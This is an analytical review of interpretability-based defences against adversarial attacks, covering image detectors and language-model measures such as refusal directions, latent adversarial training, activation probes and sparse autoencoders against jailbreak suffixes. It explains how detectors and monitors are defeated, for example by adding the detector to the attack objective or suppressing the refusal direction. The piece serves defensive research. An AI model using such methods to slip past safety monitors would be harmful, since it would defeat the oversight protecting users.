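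In a simple attack, Carlini chose a wrong label at random, generated an adversarial example that the original network classified with high confidence, and checked whether AmI's altered copy gave the same label. If not, he tried again. The attack took a median of 25 tries and changed each pixel by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit.

The two detection rates conflict less than they seem to. If every try had the same chance of success, a median of 25 tries would mean that AmI rejected about 97% of single tries. That matches the rate Tao and colleagues claimed, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying. Someone with a copy of the system can test images privately and submit only the one that works.

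Carlini's attack was only partly adaptive, because he ignored the detector when computing each perturbation and used its output only to decide when to stop. He expected an attack aimed at the detector to be much more efficient.

### A dispute over one setting

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, traced much of AmI's performance to a single number, β, which controls how much the altered network strengthens a witness. With the other settings at their defaults, a witness with activation v becomes

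v′ = v · (2.15 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))

where min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation used to scale the activations. For a witness three standard deviations above the minimum, the default β of 60 multiplies the activation by 1.20, while a β of 5 multiplies it by 1.60.

At the default, Ma and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published detection rates. They matched them exactly by choosing a different β for each attack:

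| Attack | Published rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that reproduced the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterated sign attack | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so can't choose β to suit it.

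They also generated 6,705 adversarial examples with Carlini's code. AmI detected none of them at β = 60, but they report that it detected all of them at β = 5. They conclude that AmI still works against this attack with a different value of β.

That doesn't follow, because the attack had kept only images that passed the detector at β = 60, and an attacker facing β = 5 would select different ones. Ma and colleagues also give no false-positive rate for β = 5. Stronger distortion should make the two networks disagree more often on ordinary photographs too, so catching the attacks doesn't by itself show that the detector can tell them from ordinary photographs.

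### Detectors that use attributions

Later detectors dropped human-readable attributes and looked for statistical differences between the attributions of clean and attacked images. Papers often report a detector's performance as an AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked input a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) scores each pixel by how much the predicted class's probability falls when that pixel is set to zero. The scores were more widely spread on attacked images, so the basic detector flags an image when the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores is too large. This detector missed attacks that made the network very confident in the wrong class. The full method therefore also scores pixels by their effect on neurons in the middle layers, which still showed signs of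 uncertainty. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, it detected 98% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for the network's last hidden layer. The layer has 64 neurons and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers, which a second network classifies as normal or attacked. In one example, the signature of an attacked car kept part of the pattern typical of cars and gained part of the one typical of cats. The detector had an AUC of 0.966, which hardly changed for attacks left out of its training.

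*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes X-Ensemble, which detects adversarial images using four gradient-based explanations. Four networks each take one explanation as input, a fifth takes the image itself, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) combines their outputs. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 against attackers who didn't know about it.

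The fifth network is a useful baseline because it uses no explanation. Its AUC against sign-based attacks was at least 0.98, which left little room for the explanations to improve the result. The explanations did help against attacks that minimise straight-line distance, where the fifth network scored between 0.83 and 0.97 and the full system scored 0.98 or 0.99. However, the full system's AUC on those same kinds of attack fell to about 0.8 when the attacks came from a different network.

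X-Ensemble is also designed to recover the correct prediction for an attacked image. In a preliminary test, setting the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients to zero cut the success rate of three attacks from 100% to between 64% and 67%. The finished system adds random noise to some of the high-scoring pixels and reclassifies the image. Liu and colleagues note that recovering the right prediction is usually harder than detecting the attack. On CIFAR-10, the system raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 24% to 55% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 86% to 82%.

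A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate produces about 50 false alarms for every attack. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, ML-LOO detected 66% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on a DenseNet at a 5% false-positive rate, but only 7% at a 1% rate.

### One more term in the objective

The third premise fails most clearly when the attacker can compute the detector's gradient. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors this way in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), before AmI appeared. One was a separate network that detected 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not try to evade it.

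Let D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the input, and let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's class scores, as before. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single classifier with one extra class for "adversarial":

- G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary classes
- G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class (n + 1 here means N + 1)

Suppose the ordinary scores are 2, 5 and 1. If D is 0.4, the extra class scores 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins, so the input is flagged. If the attacker lowers D to −0.2, the extra class scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the second class wins with 5. Fooling both networks is the same problem as a targeted attack on one network, so the ordinary attack works unchanged.

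The attack succeeded every time. The detector increased the size of the necessary change by only about 10% on handwritten digits and less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

A detector that uses a differentiable attribution has the same weakness, because an attacker can add the term that Zhang and colleagues used to preserve saliency maps. Yang and colleagues warned that an attacker could fool an earlier detector, a network trained on saliency maps, together with the classifier.

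*PASA* (2024) reports such a test on its own detector. PASA adds noise to an image and measures how much the class scores and the integrated-gradients map change. Its AUC against PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.98. The attacks below also tried to keep the scores, the map or both close to those of the clean image:

| Additional target of the attack | Misclassified images | Detector's AUC | Seconds per image |
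|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| Attribution map | 100% | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Class scores | 100% | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Both | 100% | 0.69 | 28.33 |

The detector still does better than chance. *PASA* suggests this is because the completeness of integrated gradients makes it hard for an attacker to keep a wrong label while restoring the original map. The attacked maps overlapped with the originals by only 43%. This supports a weak form of the third premise, but the AUC of 0.69 comes from one attack, and a better-designed attack could lower it further. The attack also takes 28 seconds instead of a fraction of a second, but that matters little to an attacker who needs only one image.

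Some detectors are harder to attack with gradient-based methods because parts of them have no gradient. Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, saying that designing them wouldn't be trivial because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable. Wang and colleagues chose a random forest for their detector because it isn't differentiable either. They attacked the detector's component networks instead and found that 26% to 45% of the resulting images escaped the full detector, although only about 10% of those also fooled the classifier. But each attack targeted a component of the detector, so the 10% figure doesn't show how well an attack on the detector and classifier together would do. Many earlier defences looked stronger than they were because they lacked usable gradients.

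### Refusal in language models

In language models, the first premise has better support. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. In 13 open chat models, suppressing that direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. They also found that a successful adversarial suffix, a gibberish-like string added to a request, suppressed the same direction, which helps explain why that attack works.

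Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several independent directions can control refusal, so guarding only one of them may not be enough.

In 2024 Lei Yu and colleagues turned this finding into a defence. They trained models to refuse harmful requests even with the refusal direction removed from their activations. Removing the direction simulates the effect of a successful attack, so they didn't have to search for attack text during training. They reported that the method made three models more resistant to a range of attacks and needed much less computation than earlier adversarial training.

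Latent adversarial training is a more general method that doesn't require anyone to identify a direction. It moves the perturbation in Mądry and colleagues' formulation from the input to a hidden layer. If h(x) is that layer's activation and g is the rest of the model, training minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y)

Activations are continuous, so the search for a perturbation can follow gradients directly, unlike a search over text. Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 to protect against failures that developers hadn't foreseen. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues then used a version that aims the perturbation at particular harmful behaviours, and improved resistance to jailbreaks with far less computation than an earlier method. However, some perturbations correspond to no possible text, so some of the training may be wasted on attacks that nobody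 could carry out.

### Classifiers that read activations

AI companies also use activations to monitor deployed models. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Running a probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes with separate classifier models. Classifiers that need little computation screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to classifiers that need more. Anthropic reported that the system used 40 times less computation than its baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. Both figures are for the whole system and don't measure the probes' contribution separately.

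Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probes performed badly when conversations were much longer than those in their training data. New probe designs helped, but the probes also needed varied training data to be broadly reliable. Combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for a small amount of compute. The work informed the monitoring of Gemini.

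Researchers have also defeated activation-based monitors with attacks aimed at them. The danger depends partly on the attacker's access, as the AmI dispute illustrates. An attacker with a copy of the model and monitor can make thousands of attempts in private, but if the model is hosted, the company can see each attempt and close the account. A monitor that would fail to protect a downloadable model may therefore still be useful for a hosted one.

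### Sparse autoencoders inside a model under attack

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, as a defence without using it to interpret anything. They left the language model's weights unchanged and inserted the trained autoencoder into one middle layer, so that every later layer received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

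They attacked six open models using about 218 harmful requests for each. The main attack was greedy coordinate gradient, the token search that interpretability researchers have also borrowed. For the defended models, the attack could follow gradients through the autoencoder. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, with and without an adversarial suffix optimised for that version of the model:

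| Model | Original, no suffix | Original, attacked | With autoencoder, no suffix | With autoencoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Overall | 30.9 | 59.4 | 16.0 | 23.2 |

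The overall success rate fell from 59.4% to 23.2%, a large drop for a change that requires no retraining. But on both Llama models with the autoencoder, the attack did worse than making the request without a suffix, and on Mistral it did the same. An attacker can always leave the suffix out, so a competent attack shouldn't score below that baseline. These results suggest that the search failed to find effective suffixes for the defended models, not that none existed.

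Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence doesn't work by hiding gradients, because the autoencoder is differentiable. However, their measurements show that it makes gradients less useful to the search. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack finished with a 31% higher loss, and successive gradients became much more alike, which they interpret as stagnation. With three times as many search steps, suffixes optimised against the defended Llama model succeeded on the original model 64% of the time, up from 24%, so the shorter attack had evidently not reached its limit.

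Their second attack, BEAST, builds a suffix without gradients. Its success rate fell from 20.4% to 9.8%, but even on the original models it succeeded less often than the plain requests, which had a 30.9% success rate. The drop therefore adds little evidence of robustness.

Protection depended on how much the autoencoder compressed the activations and on the layer where it was placed. In Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made for the original model worked on 0.9% of requests when the autoencoder used about 11 internal features at a time, and on 21.2% when it used about 310. They worked on 0.9% of requests with an autoencoder at layer 5, and on 51.4% with one at layer 35.

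This pattern fits Saiyed and colleagues' explanation that the autoencoder acts as a bottleneck. It could also arise because stronger compression discards more information, and a damaged model may be less able to give any useful answer, harmful or not. Saiyed and colleagues describe a trade-off between defence and usefulness, but they judge ordinary behaviour by how often plain harmful requests succeed, not by performance on ordinary tasks.

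They also examined which internal features the suffixes activated. The average overlap in features was 0.36 between two suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and random text. Two random texts had an overlap of 0.33. They conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, and that this explains why attacks transfer. But although the suffixes clearly differ from random text, they are hardly more similar to each other than random texts are.

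### Understanding or access

To show that a defence benefits from understanding a model, researchers would have to replace the defence's meaningful part with a meaningless one of the same strength and test whether protection weakens. For the inserted autoencoder, the natural control is a compression that loses as much information but has no interpretable features. The defence doesn't use what any feature represents, so understanding can't explain why it works, though the sparse form of the reconstruction might matter.

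The attribution-based detectors also mostly exploit access to the model. ML-LOO measures the spread of a set of scores, and a network classifies the SHAP signatures without anyone knowing what the 64 neurons represent. X-Ensemble's image-only baseline shows that gradients contain useful information about some attacks, but a detector can use an explanation that no person understands.

AmI relies on knowing what neurons respond to. Tao and colleagues found that requiring both the substitution and preservation tests detected attacks better than requiring only one, so the choice of neurons made some difference. Carlini's repeated attempts still got past the defence.

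Latent adversarial training needs only access to a hidden layer. A probe also needs labelled examples, and it can detect a harmful conversation without showing how the model would produce the answer. The work on refusal is the strongest candidate for a defence that benefited from understanding the model, since researchers identified a mechanism behind refusal, found that attacks suppressed it and trained models to keep refusing without it. Comparing the refusal direction with random directions of the same size would show how much of the benefit comes from identifying the right direction.

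To block every jailbreak, developers who found one such mechanism would also need to know that no input could produce the harmful behaviour without it. Robustness verifiers can't yet guarantee this for a whole language model.
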